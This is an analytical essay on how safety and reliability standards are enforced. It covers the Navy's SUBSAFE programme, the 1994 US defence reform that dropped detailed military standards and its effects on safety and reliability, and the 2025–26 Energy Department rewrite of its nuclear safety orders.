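The best single piece of evidence may be an accident on 8 January 2005, when the 26-year-old submarine USS San Francisco ran head-on into an underwater mountain. One crew member died and the bow was badly damaged, but the pressure hull held, the emergency blow system worked, and the submarine returned to port under its own power. The collision tested the hull and the emergency systems in a way that a year without flooding does not. It is only one case, though, and a good original design would explain the outcome about as well as good maintenance.

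### Slippage in the 1980s

By 1984 the Navy had gone 16 years without losing a submarine. That year the Naval Sea Systems Command ordered a review of SUBSAFE to check that people were still following it properly, and in September 1985 it set up the independent safety office. The office's audits found discrepancies inside the SUBSAFE boundary. A series of incidents and equipment breakdowns also raised doubts about the quality of the work, so the Navy's chief engineer appointed a group of senior experts to investigate. The loss of Challenger in January 1986 made the inquiry more urgent.

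Sullivan told Congress that the reviews found past success had led to complacency, and that "standards were beginning to be seen as goals vice hard requirements" ("vice" is naval usage for "instead of"). SUBSAFE already had a detailed manual and a certification gate, but practice had still slipped, much as Rasmussen's model predicts.

Until 1986 the Navy audited only individual submarines. Leveson reports that the Navy concluded these audits had not been rigorous or complete enough, and that people had come to assume a repeat audit would find nothing. A ship audit could catch a missing weld record, but nobody checked whether how the shipyard produced records was sound, or whether headquarters was doing its job. The Navy responded by auditing every level of the programme every two years. Field staff now audit headquarters, which has to correct the problems they find.

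This episode is better evidence for enforcement than the count of lost submarines. The Navy found the decline by examining the work, and corrected it before losing a certified submarine. The Navy is still our only source for how bad the decline was and how well the changes worked, but an admiral had little reason to invent a failure in a programme that Congress was considering as a model.

Enforcement did less to protect staffing. After the Cold War, submarine orders fell from five a year to one every two years, and by 1998 the command was losing about 750 engineers a year to retirement and resignation. It won permission to hire more people than it needed so that older engineers could train new ones. By 2002 it had hired 1,000, for a net gain of 300. NASA described SUBSAFE as "relatively immune to budget pressures", but a year later Sullivan said he still worried about whether the command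 could properly support and oversee its submarine work. The Navy can refuse to certify a submarine over a missing record, but certifying one submarine does not ensure that the Navy will have enough experienced people to judge the next.

### What others could copy

Leveson thinks most of what makes SUBSAFE work could also work in private industry. About 40,000 people take part in the programme, and most of the workers and companies are private contractors. This shows that private firms can meet strict requirements when a powerful customer insists on them, but it is weaker evidence that a firm would hold itself to such requirements. Electric Boat, one of the two yards that build the Navy's submarines, existed only to build submarines, so it had a strong reason to avoid having the Navy reject one.

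The Navy writes the rules, buys the submarines, operates them and decides when they may sail. In a private industry, a regulator or an insurer would need the power to refuse. Licensing can provide that power without a state monopoly, but the regulator will usually know less about the design than the Navy does. The Navy can specify how to build a safe hull because it has built many generations of them. But when a technology is new, the Navy's contractor proposes a method, and the Navy reviews and approves it.

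The personal stake of the people involved would also be hard to reproduce. More than 100,000 people in the Navy have been to sea in submarines, and designers and senior managers routinely go along on sea trials. Very few NASA staff have flown on a spacecraft they worked on.

Other parts would work outside a navy. Any organisation can define a boundary around its most dangerous systems, refuse to count work that left no record, take the power to grant waivers away from project managers and let outsiders audit its headquarters. But the requirements have to be achievable. If a project cannot meet them, its managers must either stop work or issue waivers all the time. They are likely to choose waivers, as NASA did for more than 3,000 critical Shuttle components.

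Separate offices may not be essential either. Naval Reactors, which runs the Navy's nuclear propulsion, both sets its own requirements and checks compliance with them. It has a small independent safety group but makes everyone, including project officers, responsible for reactor safety. NASA reported that Naval Reactors had never had a reactor accident. Bowman, who directed Naval Reactors, credited its success to a culture of safety (*Statement of Admiral F. L. "Skip" Bowman*). The founder, Admiral Hyman Rickover, ran the organisation for 34 years, which gave that culture unusual support. In both Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE, staff treat written requirements as binding, and inspectors from headquarters check the work.

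NASA had considered copying the Navy before it lost Columbia. Its interim report, dated 20 December 2002, 27 days before Columbia's last launch, suggested adopting the Navy's model for checking compliance and ending programme managers' power to waive core safety requirements on their own for future spacecraft. The report added that these suggestions did not mean NASA's existing processes were inadequate.

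### Cost and narrow scope

SUBSAFE makes submarines more expensive to build and maintain. It can require a shipyard to redo sound work because the paperwork is missing. The shortage of parts in the 1960s also shows that strict quality rules can keep submarines in port. Sullivan gave Congress no figure for the cost, so it is hard to say whether the same money would have saved more lives elsewhere.

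Supporters can reply that the narrow boundary keeps the cost down, because the most demanding rules apply to only part of the submarine. The Navy can also drop a requirement when it has evidence that the requirement is excessive. Its maintenance planners have used years of reliability data to replace very cautious schedules from the late 1960s. NASA found that clear written requirements helped the Navy and Electric Boat cut staff in the 1990s.

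SUBSAFE's narrow scope excludes other deadly hazards, such as torpedo explosions (the likely cause of Scorpion's loss) and fires like the one aboard USS Bonefish in 1988. The Navy answers that other programmes cover those hazards, and that extending SUBSAFE to all of them would dilute it. This argument is convincing for the reactor, which has its own equally strict regime. For other hazards, whether it is convincing depends on how well the Navy enforces the rules that apply to them.

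The Navy has also redrawn SUBSAFE's boundary, citing better recovery systems and tighter control of materials. Those may be good reasons, but moving a component outside the boundary ends the special checks on it without anyone having to ask for a waiver. The committee that defines the programme's scope includes the submarine programme managers.

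## What happened when US defence dropped its detailed standards

On 29 June 1994, the US defence secretary, William Perry, told the armed forces to stop relying on military specifications and standards, the detailed documents they had used to buy weapons for decades. In most of the department, anyone who wanted to put a military standard in a contract for a new system now needed permission. Naval Reactors was exempt because, by law, its director chooses the standards for nuclear propulsion.

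By 2001 the department had cancelled thousands of these documents, including its main reliability standard. Its safety standard survived, but without the descriptions of the tasks safety engineers should do. From 2004 the department put many of the requirements back. This is about as close as engineering has come to an experiment on detailed standards, since one organisation removed the detail at a known time and kept buying the same kinds of product. The effect of removing the detail is hard to isolate, though, because the department was also losing the people who had applied the standards.

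### Perry's order

A military specification describes a product, and a military standard describes how to make, test or manage it. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, gives the example of an electrical circuit in *DOD Begins Program to Reform Specifications and Standards* (1994). The specification might name the kind of wire, and the standard might cover how to fasten it and which tests to run. GAO says these documents helped equipment from different makers work together and perform in extreme conditions, and protected the government against fraud.

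Perry wanted to buy more from ordinary companies. He argued in the memorandum announcing the policy, the Department of Defense's *Specifications & Standards* (1994), that this would lower costs and give the armed forces the latest commercial technology. The Los Angeles Times' *Perry Begins Overhaul of Defense Procurement* reported his complaint that military specifications had isolated defence firms from the rest of American business, and that weapons contained older technology than new commercial products. Many of the specifications were also out of date, and Perry ordered his officials to find and remove them.

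According to Government Executive's *Reforming the Standards* (1996), the department expected to save close to $1 billion a year. It had little evidence for this figure. GAO found that 14 of the 24 recommendations drawn up by a team of officials for the reform mentioned savings, but only two included a dollar amount. GAO also criticised the measures of progress, most of which recorded whether something had happened or counted documents. They could show that the department was using fewer military standards, but not whether it was buying better or cheaper weapons.

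The Department of Defense's *Performance Specification Guide SD-15* dates the preference for stating results instead of methods to 1952, and GAO found similar versions of 17 of the 24 recommendations in earlier reports. Perry made the preference much harder to ignore. Programme managers first had to try to state the performance they wanted and, if that was impracticable, use a civilian standard. They could cite a military standard only as a last resort and with a waiver from the official who decided whether the programme could go ahead.

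Under SUBSAFE, a programme manager needs a waiver to leave a requirement out, whereas under Perry's reform managers needed one to put a requirement in. This reversed the usual incentive, because managers could ask for less safety or reliability work without any paperwork but needed a waiver to specify that work by citing a military standard.

The memorandum also weakened enforcement. Perry told managers to treat standards for management and manufacturing as guidance only, and gave his officials two years to cancel, convert or justify them. He ordered the services to reduce direct government oversight by relying on contractors' process controls in place of some testing and inspection.

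By early 2001, the Defense Standardization Program (2001), the office that manages these documents, considered the reform finished. The services had reviewed more than 29,000 specifications and standards, cancelled over 9,600 (3,500 of which had replacements), and closed another 8,100 to new designs. The cancelled and closed documents made up about 60% of the total. The rest stayed in use, though the guide to performance specifications describes a persistent misconception that the department had cancelled every detailed specification.

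An early assessment, the *Performance Requirements Study* (1999), found many anecdotes of purchases that had gone well under the new approach, but it was too soon to judge most of the contracts the study examined in depth.

### The safety standard loses its tasks

System safety means looking for a system's hazards from the first design onwards, and removing or controlling them before they hurt anyone. The US Department of Defense's standard for this work is MIL-STD-882. When the first version appeared in 1969, system safety became mandatory for everything the department bought. The standard had grown through several revisions by the 1990s. Smith (2008), in *Update on Revisions to MIL-STD-882*, called it the "bible" of system safety for defence programmes.

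Version C, from January 1993, described individual tasks, such as writing a safety programme plan, which officials could cite in a contract. When the reform reached the standard, the department allowed it to continue on condition that it described what to achieve and not how. Version D, published in February 2000, dropped the task descriptions and kept eight steps:

1. Document the approach to safety.
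2. Identify the hazards.
3. Assess the risk from each.
4. Identify ways to reduce the risk.
5. Reduce it to an acceptable level.
6. Verify the reduction.
7. Have the appropriate authority accept the risk that remains.
8. Track the hazards for as long as the system is in use.

These steps are hard to object to, and a good team with enough money could do excellent work under them. But the second step is close to the rule "hazards shall be identified", which does not set a number of analyses for an auditor to check. A contract could still have listed the analyses, but whoever wrote it would have had to write the descriptions themselves or find the old ones.

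Nine years later, two people who were working on the next revision described what had followed. In *Overview of Draft MIL-STD-882D w/CHANGE 1*, Smith and Forbes (2009), a consultant and an Air Force official, told a conference of defence engineers that "both System Safety and MIL-STD-882D atrophied". They gave several reasons:

- Government and industry had both recognised that the shorter standard would need guidance on how to use it, and neither provided enough. The first formal guidance was a training course in April 2005, which Smith and Forbes thought should have existed in 2000.
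- No departmental policy required programmes to use version D.
- A programme office could put version D in a contract without special approval, but there was confusion about this.
- The department's main instruction on buying weapons, reissued in 2003, had little to say about safety, and what it did say was confusing.

Only the first of these reasons concerns missing detail. The others concern whether anyone had to use the standard, or knew that they could.

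The verdict needs some caution because Smith and Forbes wanted a stronger standard, which gave them a reason to stress the weakness of the existing one. They also gave no figures for safety staff, hazard analyses or accidents, so "atrophied" could mean a modest decline or a severe one. Still, they were close to the work, and part of their complaint was that their own side had failed to write guidance. Their account also fits what Rasmussen would have predicted for work that costs money and that nobody insists on.

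### The repair started with a mandate

In May 2003 the defence secretary, by then Donald Rumsfeld, ordered the department to reduce preventable accidents. A council of officials set up task forces, one of which dealt with how programmes bought weapons. The department then rebuilt its rules in stages.

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| September 2004 | Programmes had to use version D, and managers had to report the state of their risks at programme reviews. |
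| April 2005 | The department's training university offered the first formal course on using version D. |
| November 2006 | Managers had to cover every high or serious risk at every programme review. |
| March 2007 | Someone with the authority to do so had to accept a known risk formally before the system exposed people to it. For high and serious risks, a representative of the users had to agree. |
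| December 2008 | The main instruction on buying weapons took in these rules. |
| May 2012 | Version E brought back the task descriptions, as options. |

The department therefore restored the obligation to use the standard almost eight years before it restored the tasks. Its officials seem to have regarded the missing obligation as the more urgent problem, or at least the one they could fix faster. A memorandum takes one signature, whereas revising a standard can take years, as Walker (2012) shows in *MIL-STD-882E*. The revision began in 2003 and went through several drafts. In 2011, service representatives reviewed the text paragraph by paragraph and had to agree unanimously on every change. A final round of consultation brought 522 comments.

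The rule of March 2007 brought back enforcement and a small amount of detail together. The department applied that detail to a decision it wanted someone to be able to check. The rule specifies an act, when it must happen and who has to agree to it. It also produces a record, so an investigator can look for the signed acceptance of a hazard and compare its date with the day the system went into service.

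Smith reported that both government and industry had asked for the old task descriptions back so that they could cite them in contracts. Industry wanted them even though the reform had set out to free contractors from this kind of text. With a description that everyone knows, customers don't each have to write their own, and bidders know how much work to price.

But the drafters decided early on that the tasks would be optional. Under version E's scope statement (Department of Defense, 2012), a contract that cites the standard without naming a task makes only Sections 3 and 4 binding. Section 3 contains the definitions. Section 4 sets out the eight-part process in more detail than version D did, including the data that a contractor must record for each hazard.

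Making the tasks optional is reasonable because one standard has to serve every kind of programme. The new tasks include an analysis of how hazards arise when several large systems work together, which would be wasted on a simple piece of equipment. But a programme office can also leave a hazard analysis out of its contract without asking anyone for a waiver, because the standard never required the analysis. The contractor has to do any task the contract names, but the people who choose the tasks also have a budget and a schedule to meet. The detailed tasks in Version E apply only where a programme office asks for them, and the offices that ask may be those least likely to neglect safety work anyway.

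Neither Walker nor Smith and Forbes compare accidents before and after these changes. The history of MIL-STD-882 shows what the people in charge thought had gone wrong and how they responded. Reliability is the best place to look for evidence on results.

### Reliability after the old standard

Reliability is the probability that a system will work without failure for a given time under given conditions. It differs from safety because a lorry that won't start is unreliable but harmless, while one that always starts can still be dangerous to drive. The two overlap when a failure puts someone at risk, as when an amphibious troop carrier's main computer failed and froze the steering while the vehicle was in the water.

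Reliability work is similar to safety work. Engineers analyse how parts might fail, test them, and track whether their fixes have worked, and a manager who is short of money can cut any of these tasks without an immediate penalty. The defence department also tested its weapons against numerical reliability targets, so there are figures to examine.

In 1998 the department cancelled its main standard for this work, MIL-STD-785B, which dated from 1980. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a study the department requested, collected figures on operational tests, in which the armed forces try out a new system under realistic conditions near the end of its development. The table below restates them all as failure rates. Its last column counts back 10 to 15 years, which is how long the Council says such systems take to develop.

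| Tests held | What was tested | Missed the reliability target | Development probably began |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985–1990 | Major programmes, all services | 59% | 1970–1980 |
| 1996–2000 | Major programmes, all services | 80% | 1981–1990 |
| 1997–2006 | Major Army programmes | About 67% | 1982–1996 |
| 2006–2011 | 52 systems reported to Congress | 50% | 1991–2001 |

The timing makes it hard to attribute the rise from 59% to 80% to the reform, though people often do. Most of the systems tested between 1996 and 2000 began development in the 1980s, when MIL-STD-785B was in force, and the department cancelled the standard only in the middle of that testing period. The cancellation can have affected at most the last stage of their development. Perry's wider reform came a few years earlier, but still too late to shape most of the original designs.

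Something else must explain much of the decline. One good candidate is the loss of staff. GAO reported in 1994 that the department's acquisition workforce, the people who buy and oversee weapons, had already shrunk by 23%, or 134,000 jobs, since 1988. Another good candidate is that the department stopped using reliability growth, a cycle of testing a system, fixing whatever fails and testing it again, while tracking whether failures are becoming rare fast enough to reach the target. The Defense Science Board, a panel of advisers to the department, found in a 2008 report that this had happened more than 15 years earlier, by about 1993, according to the National Research Council's summary.

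MIL-STD-785B depended on that cycle. Critics of the standard said it assumed that about 30% of a system's reliability would come from design choices and 70% from growth during testing. If the Board was right, the department gave up the activity its own standard relied on most, five years before it gave up the standard. The work would then have eroded while a detailed document was still in effect, which suggests that detail without enforcement does little to prevent erosion.

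The figures after 2000 are also hard to interpret. The systems tested between 2006 and 2011 were the most exposed to the reform, since many of them began in the 1990s. Half of them missed their targets, compared with 59% in the late 1980s. But with only 52 systems, the margin of error is roughly 14 percentage points either way, so they may have done no better or worse than systems from before the reform.

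The table's rows may not measure the same thing, either. The Pentagon's testing office also reported that 30% of 170 systems since 1985 had failed to demonstrate their reliability, far below most of the figures in the table. A system can fail one test and pass a later one, and this may account for some of the gap.

The Board's reliability figures for the Army start in 1997, so they show that reliability was poor in the decade after the reform, but not whether it had been better before. These figures are still often quoted as evidence against the reform. The Board did find that reliability declined substantially among Navy systems between 1999 and 2007.

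Programmes can also miss a target because it was set too high. GAO auditors examined seven weapon programmes for *Senior Leaders Should Emphasize Key Practices to Improve Weapon System Reliability* (2020) and judged that four had started with unrealistic reliability requirements. The targets for the V-22, which takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane, came from older and simpler helicopters. If targets rose faster than engineering improved, a larger share of programmes would have missed them even with no loss of effort.

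Officials who had watched the reform were less hesitant about its effects. Frank Kendall, then the department's acting head of acquisition, told the National Research Council that the problem became very serious in the mid-1990s. He blamed a combination of the loss of military standards, severe staff cuts, and the defence secretary's office withdrawing from oversight of reliability and quality. The Defense Science Board blamed similar changes, as well as the retirement of the most experienced people. Neither Kendall nor the board estimated how much each change had contributed.

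According to the Council, industry went on following the procedures in MIL-STD-785B after the department cancelled it, which is further evidence that the missing text was not to blame. Contractors still knew what the old standard recommended, but they had lost a customer who required the work and had enough specialists to check it. Department officials told GAO that after the reform they left much of the responsibility for reliability to contractors. Government staff, they said, concentrated on the operational tests at the end, by which time a design is expensive to change.

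### The requirements return, but few managers refuse

In 2008 the Defense Science Board called for a standard of best practice that contractors could use. A committee from industry, universities and the armed forces wrote one, ANSI/GEIA-STD-0009, and the Department of Defense adopted it. Contractors who use it must write a reliability plan that describes every activity and sets out its schedule, staff and funding. They must also analyse each failure until they find its root cause.

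The new standard is stricter than having none, but it is still general. By its own terms, it does not mandate the methods or tools a developer should use. The National Research Council supported it but pointed out how much it leaves open. For example, it calls for an initial estimate of reliability but does not explain how to make one for a system that exists only in diagrams. The standard is not compulsory across the department. The programme manager and the contractor can agree to use it, and they negotiate how to tailor it.

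Stronger rules followed. A 2009 law required programmes to have a plan for reliability growth. In 2010 the Pentagon's testing office announced that all contracts would require at least the practices in the new standard. A 2011 directive required managers to plot growth curves and report on them at reviews.

The share of test plans with a documented reliability strategy rose from 20% in fiscal 2009 to 65% a year later. The testing office rejected three plans because they included too little on reliability. Yet in 2015 the National Research Council found no significant improvement in the share of systems that met their targets, and systems were still entering operational tests without having shown the reliability they needed.

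The Council offered two possible explanations. It may have been too early to tell, since a system begun under the 2008 standard would reach its operational test in about 2018 at the earliest. Or programmes may have been writing better reports without doing better work, which is a familiar weakness of standards that require a document. The evidence up to 2015 cannot rule out this second explanation.

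Requirements alone might still have failed if contractors could miss them without losing the programme. Of the 52 systems reported to Congress between 2006 and 2011, half missed their reliability targets and the testing office judged 30% unsuitable for use, but the department cancelled none of them. There may have been good reasons to keep each one, since cancellation is a drastic penalty for a weapon that the armed forces need. But a contractor looking at that record would conclude that missing the target did not put the programme at risk. The Navy does enforce its submarine standards, and keeps a submarine in port if a weld record is missing.

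The seven programmes the GAO reviewed often put schedule and cost ahead of reliability, and five of them postponed important reliability work until late in development. On the F-22 fighter, the Air Force expected the contractor to do the reliability engineering. At times nobody in the programme's leadership was responsible for reliability alone, and the official who oversaw it also managed the supply chain. A 2010 memorandum from the testing office put the cost of raising the aircraft's reliability to an acceptable level at $700 million.

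The neatest comparison comes from the F-35 fighter programme, which had five measures of reliability but put only two in the contract. By August 2018, two of the aircraft's three versions had missed the minimum on all three omitted measures, and the third had met only one. This is what one would expect if contractors concentrate on what they have promised. But this is only one programme, and the department may have left out the measures that were hardest to meet.

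Financial incentives did not always substitute for a firm requirement. The Army offered the maker of a new armoured vehicle up to $16 million if it demonstrated 80% of the required reliability before early production. The company had put too few people on reliability and did not earn the fee.

The three newest programmes, which started development in 2012 and 2014, followed more of the practices GAO recommends than the four older ones did. This is some evidence that the new requirements, or the attention that came with them, were starting to work. But GAO also found that the department's guidance put little emphasis on these practices, though it mentioned them all. The department's main reliability guide dated from 2005, and officials said people did not use it consistently.

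GAO's comparison with private companies also shows that Perry's reform overlooked why such companies build reliable products without military standards. Firms such as Ford and the engine maker Cummins pay for repairs under warranty and lose customers when products fail, so they bring in reliability engineers early and visit their suppliers' test laboratories. In defence, the government usually pays for the repairs. The reform gave defence contractors some of the freedom of commercial firms without exposing them to the same losses. The testing office argued in its 2010 memorandum that a company will not bid to build a reliable weapon if a rival can win with a cheaper, less reliable one. A binding requirement on all bidders removes that advantage.

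### Satellites and "insight, not oversight"

The Air Force took the reform further than Perry had asked. Under an approach called total system performance responsibility, it gave a contractor control of a whole programme as long as the product met a few broad requirements. Government staff were supposed to have "insight, not oversight". *Acquisition Reform Regimes on Their Own Terms* (Lewis, Hastings and colleagues, 2019) traces the effects on military space programmes.

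Their main example is SBIRS-High, satellites that detect missile launches by their heat. At a 2002 meeting, the programme's manager revealed that the way the Air Force had set up the contract had left him with no warning of the contractor's growing technical and cost problems. A panel on space programmes condemned the arrangement. In 2003 the commander of the Air Force's space and missile centre told his staff to use specifications and standards more when they invited bids.

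A detailed contract would have given the SBIRS-High manager a dated list of analyses and test reports to expect, and any missing item would have been a warning. Because he could check only the final performance, he could not expect to learn much until the satellites were nearly finished.

Lewis and colleagues report that, across all weapons, the average cost per unit grew by 66% in programmes from 1994 to 2000, the years of a reform meant to save money. In the four other periods they cover between 1970 and 2009, growth ranged from 19% to 36%. These figures are weak evidence about detailed standards, though. The Air Force's hands-off approach spread further after 2001, when the department relied almost completely on contractors to manage some large programmes, yet cost growth in that period fell back to 19%. Most programmes also run through more than one period, so it is hard to attribute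 cost growth to any single policy.

The reform also had successes. Its supporters usually cite the Joint Direct Attack Munition, a kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a guided one. The kit is cheap enough to test many times, and the customer can see whether it hits the target, so it makes sense to specify the result and leave the method to the company. The customer has few chances to check results this way with a satellite, or with a safety programme meant to prevent something rare.

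### Standards and staff went together

The department cut its expert staff at the same time as it cancelled the standards, which complicates using this reform as evidence. Any drop in reliability may have been due entirely to the loss of engineers.

The two changes were connected, however. According to Lewis and colleagues, a House of Representatives report called for a 25% cut in the acquisition workforce and justified it partly by the reforms' simpler procedures. Congress settled on 15%. It seems natural that fewer rules became an argument for fewer staff, since a manager can more easily defend a post when a standard lists the work it exists to do. The reforms may therefore be responsible for some of the harm from losing staff.

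Dropping the standards did not cause all of the decline in the workforce. The workforce had been shrinking since 1988, as the Cold War ended and budgets fell, and would have kept shrinking under any set of standards. SUBSAFE kept its rules throughout the 1990s, and the command that ran it still lost hundreds of engineers a year. Naval Reactors, which Perry's order left alone, differed from the rest of the department in too many other ways to be a useful comparison group.

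The evidence most strongly supports the need for enforcement. After 2000 the department had a short safety standard that nobody had to use, and the people responsible for it reported that both the standard and safety practice had declined. The department also set precise numerical targets for reliability, but accepted weapons that missed them. In both cases, there was no consequence for ignoring the requirement. The separate effect of detail is less clear. The evidence for it comes mainly from engineers who asked for their task descriptions back and from one satellite manager who found out too late that the detail mattered.

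The department ended Perry's waiver requirement in March 2005, when it decided that programmes had learned to state requirements as performance and to use military standards properly. By then managers had worked for more than a decade under a rule that treated detailed standards as the exception. Cancelled documents remained difficult to restore. *Military Standards and Specifications Requiring Defense Standardization Council Approval* (Defense Standardization Program, 2011) listed those that no office could bring back without permission from a council of senior officials. Five years later the programme's director, Saunders (2016), denied rumours that hundreds of the old standards were about to return.

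## What is lost and kept when short rules replace long ones

The US defence department cancelled some of its standards and removed the task descriptions from others, such as MIL-STD-882. But when a short provision replaces a long one, a duty can survive in weaker words or in a document that somebody else controls. Where the duty ends up affects who can notice that the work has stopped and whether they can do anything about it.

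### Where a duty can go

Suppose a long rule requires a chemical plant to test every relief valve once a year and send the results to a regulator. (A relief valve opens before pressure can burst the vessel.) The government then replaces the rule with one sentence requiring operators to keep pressure equipment safe. Five things can happen to the valve tests.

| What happens to the duty | Who can see whether the plant tests its valves | Who can make it do so |
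|---|---|---|
| Officials delete it. | The plant's staff, and any inspector who thinks to ask. | Nobody directly. The regulator would have to show that untested valves make the equipment unsafe. |
| Officials soften it, so that the plant "should" or "may" test. | The regulator, as long as the plant still sends its results. | Nobody, though an inspector can ask for a reason. |
| It moves to guidance. | Anyone can read the recommended method, but the plant may have chosen another. | The regulator can use the guidance as evidence of what "safe" means, and the plant can dispute it. |
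| It moves to an industry standard. | Engineers who have a copy, which they often have to buy. | The regulator, if a rule or contract makes the standard binding. Otherwise perhaps an insurer or a customer. |
| The company writes its own procedure. | The company, and inspectors with a right to read the procedure. | The company's managers, or the regulator if the licence obliges the company to follow its procedures. |

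The plant might keep testing its valves for years after any of these changes, so the effect can be slow to appear. Comparing the length of the old and new rules will reveal a deleted requirement, but not one weakened from "must" to "may", because that edit barely changes the length.

Each of the last three outcomes has an advantage. Officials can usually update guidance faster than they can amend a regulation. The engineers who write industry standards tend to know the technology better than a ministry does, although many of them work for the companies that must comply. A company's own procedure can fit its plant exactly, and offshore safety cases depend on this. But a manager who wants to save money on valve tests can also rewrite the procedure, and an outsider may never see the earlier version.

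### A third of the pages

In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses commercial reactors, while the Department of Energy regulates its own, which have mostly served research and weapons work. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the department to approve at least three experimental reactors, with the goal of each sustaining a chain reaction by 4 July 2026. Private companies would build them, some outside the national laboratories. To speed up approval, officials rewrote the department's "orders", internal directives that bind a company through its contract.

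Brumfiel (2026), in *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules*, reported for NPR that the rewrite cut more than 750 pages and left about a third of the original length. Seven security directives totaling over 500 pages became a single 23-page order, so security accounts for nearly two-thirds of the cut. On the same figures, the other orders lost a little under half their pages. The security order no longer has detailed requirements for firearms training and emergency drills, or limits on guards' working hours. Whole chapters on securing nuclear material became bullet points.

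The wording of the rules is better evidence than a page count, which cannot show whether the missing pages mattered, since long rules also collect duplicates and dead references. The Department of Energy's *Radiation Protection of the Public and the Environment* (2011), last amended in January 2025, contained the earlier requirements. The department's *Radiation Protection of the Public and the Environment* (2025) replaced it for facilities authorised by the Office of Nuclear Energy, including the new reactors.

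| Subject | Earlier order | New order |
|---|---|---|
| Radioactive liquid in public sewers | Discharges "are prohibited" unless the operator meets eight conditions. | Discharges "should be avoided" unless the operator meets three. |
| Groundwater | The department "must ensure" that operators document and carry out monitoring. | Monitoring "may be implemented, as appropriate". |
| Wildlife | Activities "must be conducted in a manner that protects populations" of animals and plants. | "Consideration may be given to avoiding or minimizing, if practical," harm to them. |

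The Department of Energy's *Authorization Pathway for Nuclear Facilities* (2025), the standard that governs approval of the new reactors, defines "must" as a requirement, "should" as a recommendation and "may" as a matter of discretion.

The new order changed the sewer rule's requirements as well as its verb. The earlier order capped a site's yearly discharges at 5 curies of tritium, 1 curie of carbon-14 and 1 curie of everything else combined. It also required a yearly report to local officials, and the best available technology for more concentrated discharges. The new order has none of these. It still requires that the material dissolve or disperse readily in water, and that operators limit long-term build-up at the treatment works and tell the works about unusual discharges. Brumfiel left out these remaining requirements and described the order as saying only that operators should avoid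 discharging radioactive material into sewers. An inspector could check the old cap by adding up a year's releases, but has to use judgement to decide whether an operator has done enough to limit build-up. Local officials also no longer get a yearly report that might prompt questions.

The earlier order required operators to document the condition of the groundwater beforehand, the possible sources of contamination, a strategy for controlling them and a method of monitoring, so an auditor could check for each document. The new order requires operators to give "consideration" to protecting groundwater but makes each of those documents optional, so an operator could decide that none was necessary and still comply.

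The new order keeps several firm requirements. Nobody off the site may receive more than 100 millirem of radiation a year from the department's activities, the same overall limit as before. Operators must still monitor their releases, comply with federal limits on radioactive air pollution, and never dispose of liquids by letting them filter through a column of soil. The new order also removes an exception that let a senior official temporarily raise the public limit to as much as 500 millirem.

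The new order still has a general route to exemptions, but it changes who approves them. An exemption for a nuclear facility used to need the agreement of the Central Technical Authority. Now an approval authority within the Office of Nuclear Energy decides alone, within 14 days of receiving a substantially complete request. This moves the power to waive requirements closer to the programme that wants the waivers, the opposite of what investigators urged NASA to do after the Columbia accident.

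### An engineer for each safety system

The Department of Energy's *Facility Safety* (2012) listed five aims. The fifth was a programme of "cognizant system engineers", which gave each critical safety system an engineer whose job was to understand it. *Facility Safety* (2025), which replaces the 2012 document for the new reactors, lists only the first four aims.

This is a clear example of deletion. The duty was easy to audit, because an inspector could ask for the list of systems and the name beside each. A sensible company will probably still appoint such engineers. But a company could later give one engineer six systems, or leave a post empty when someone retires, without breaking the order.

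The shorter order was soon extended beyond the pilot programme. In February 2026 the Department of Energy reworded the order's scope to cover the whole Office of Nuclear Energy. On 5 August, a month after the president's deadline, the department's *Facility Safety* (2026) replaced the 2012 order across the department, including at the agency that looks after US nuclear weapons. Officials seem to have used the pilot's order as a draft, because the same garbled sentence about "Configuration Management Facility safety requirements" appears near the top of both.

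The August order restores a fifth aim, a programme of configuration management. Contractors must keep design documents up to date, control changes to safety systems and periodically assess the systems' condition. This brings back part of what the engineers did, but without a named person for each system. The order also allows exemptions from the periodic reviews where indicators show "stable, low-risk conditions". If those indicators come partly from the reviews, a contractor can use a good record to justify ending the checks that produced it. Exemptions would be reasonable if the indicators came from other sources.

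Some requirements also became looser between the pilot's version and the one for the whole department:

- The pilot's order required several physical barriers against a release of radioactive material. The later one requires several "controls", which could include procedures for staff to follow.
- Under the pilot's order, a company that wanted to depart from an industry code needed the department's approval. Under the later one, the contractor approves its own exemptions, although any substitute it adopts must be at least as safe.
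- The later order names two different approvers for alternatives to the usual standard on whether a safety system can survive a single failure. One section assigns the decision to the department, and another to the contractor.

Department reviewers may still see these exemptions, since contractors have to list them in a file that the department examines along with the design. However, a different person now has the power to refuse them.

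### As low as reasonably achievable

For decades, the Energy Department and the NRC have required operators to keep radiation exposure as low as reasonably achievable, even when it is already under the legal limit, a principle known as ALARA. The department's new orders drop it. Tison Campbell, a former NRC lawyer, told Brumfiel that companies could then build with less concrete shielding and let staff work longer shifts, which would save money and might raise workers' doses.

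Kathryn Huff, who ran the department's nuclear energy office from 2022 to 2024, told Brumfiel that people had often applied the ALARA principle more strictly than was reasonable, and that it was worth reconsidering. Emily Caffrey, a health physicist, agreed that lowering doses had cost the industry money but did not think the principle had been a major problem.

Removing ALARA takes away a goal-based standard and leaves only the fixed limit, although people often describe rewrites like this as a move from detailed rules to goals. Suppose a design would expose a neighbour to 90 millirem a year, and a cheap extra wall would bring that down to 10. The design already complies with a limit of 100 millirem, so only ALARA would require the operator to consider the wall and document the decision.

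Brumfiel also found that, unusually, officials had begun taking ALARA out of the orders by August 2025, before Chris Wright, the energy secretary, approved its end in a memo in January 2026. The department told NPR that "the ALARA standards have not changed". That is hard to reconcile with Wright's memo, unless the department meant that a separate federal regulation on workers' exposure was still in force.

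### Who had the rules, and when

The department approved the facility safety order in August 2025 and the new radiation order in November. It gave the rewritten orders to the ten companies in the programme, but the public did not learn of them until Brumfiel's report on 28 January 2026. The department called the companies' copies early ones, part of an "iterative effort" to develop the rules, although NPR's copies were marked "Approved" on the cover.

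By late February the orders were on a government website in Idaho (Michigan Public, 2026). *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* reports that NPR had requested them under the Freedom of Information Act and received a letter confirming publication. The facility safety order had therefore been in force for about six months before outsiders could compare it with the old one. The Department of Energy standard on approvals was available sooner, because the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a non-profit group, had it on its website by December.

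All of this was legal. The Department of Energy has to publish proposed changes to a federal regulation and invite comments, but it can change its own orders internally. In January 2026, for example, it proposed to relax worker-safety rules for the same programme's reactors, including some on welding and breathing equipment. Because those rules were regulations, it had to open a public docket and accept comments until 20 February. Anyone deciding which document to put a safety duty in should therefore consider how officials can later change that document, as well as how strictly it binds.

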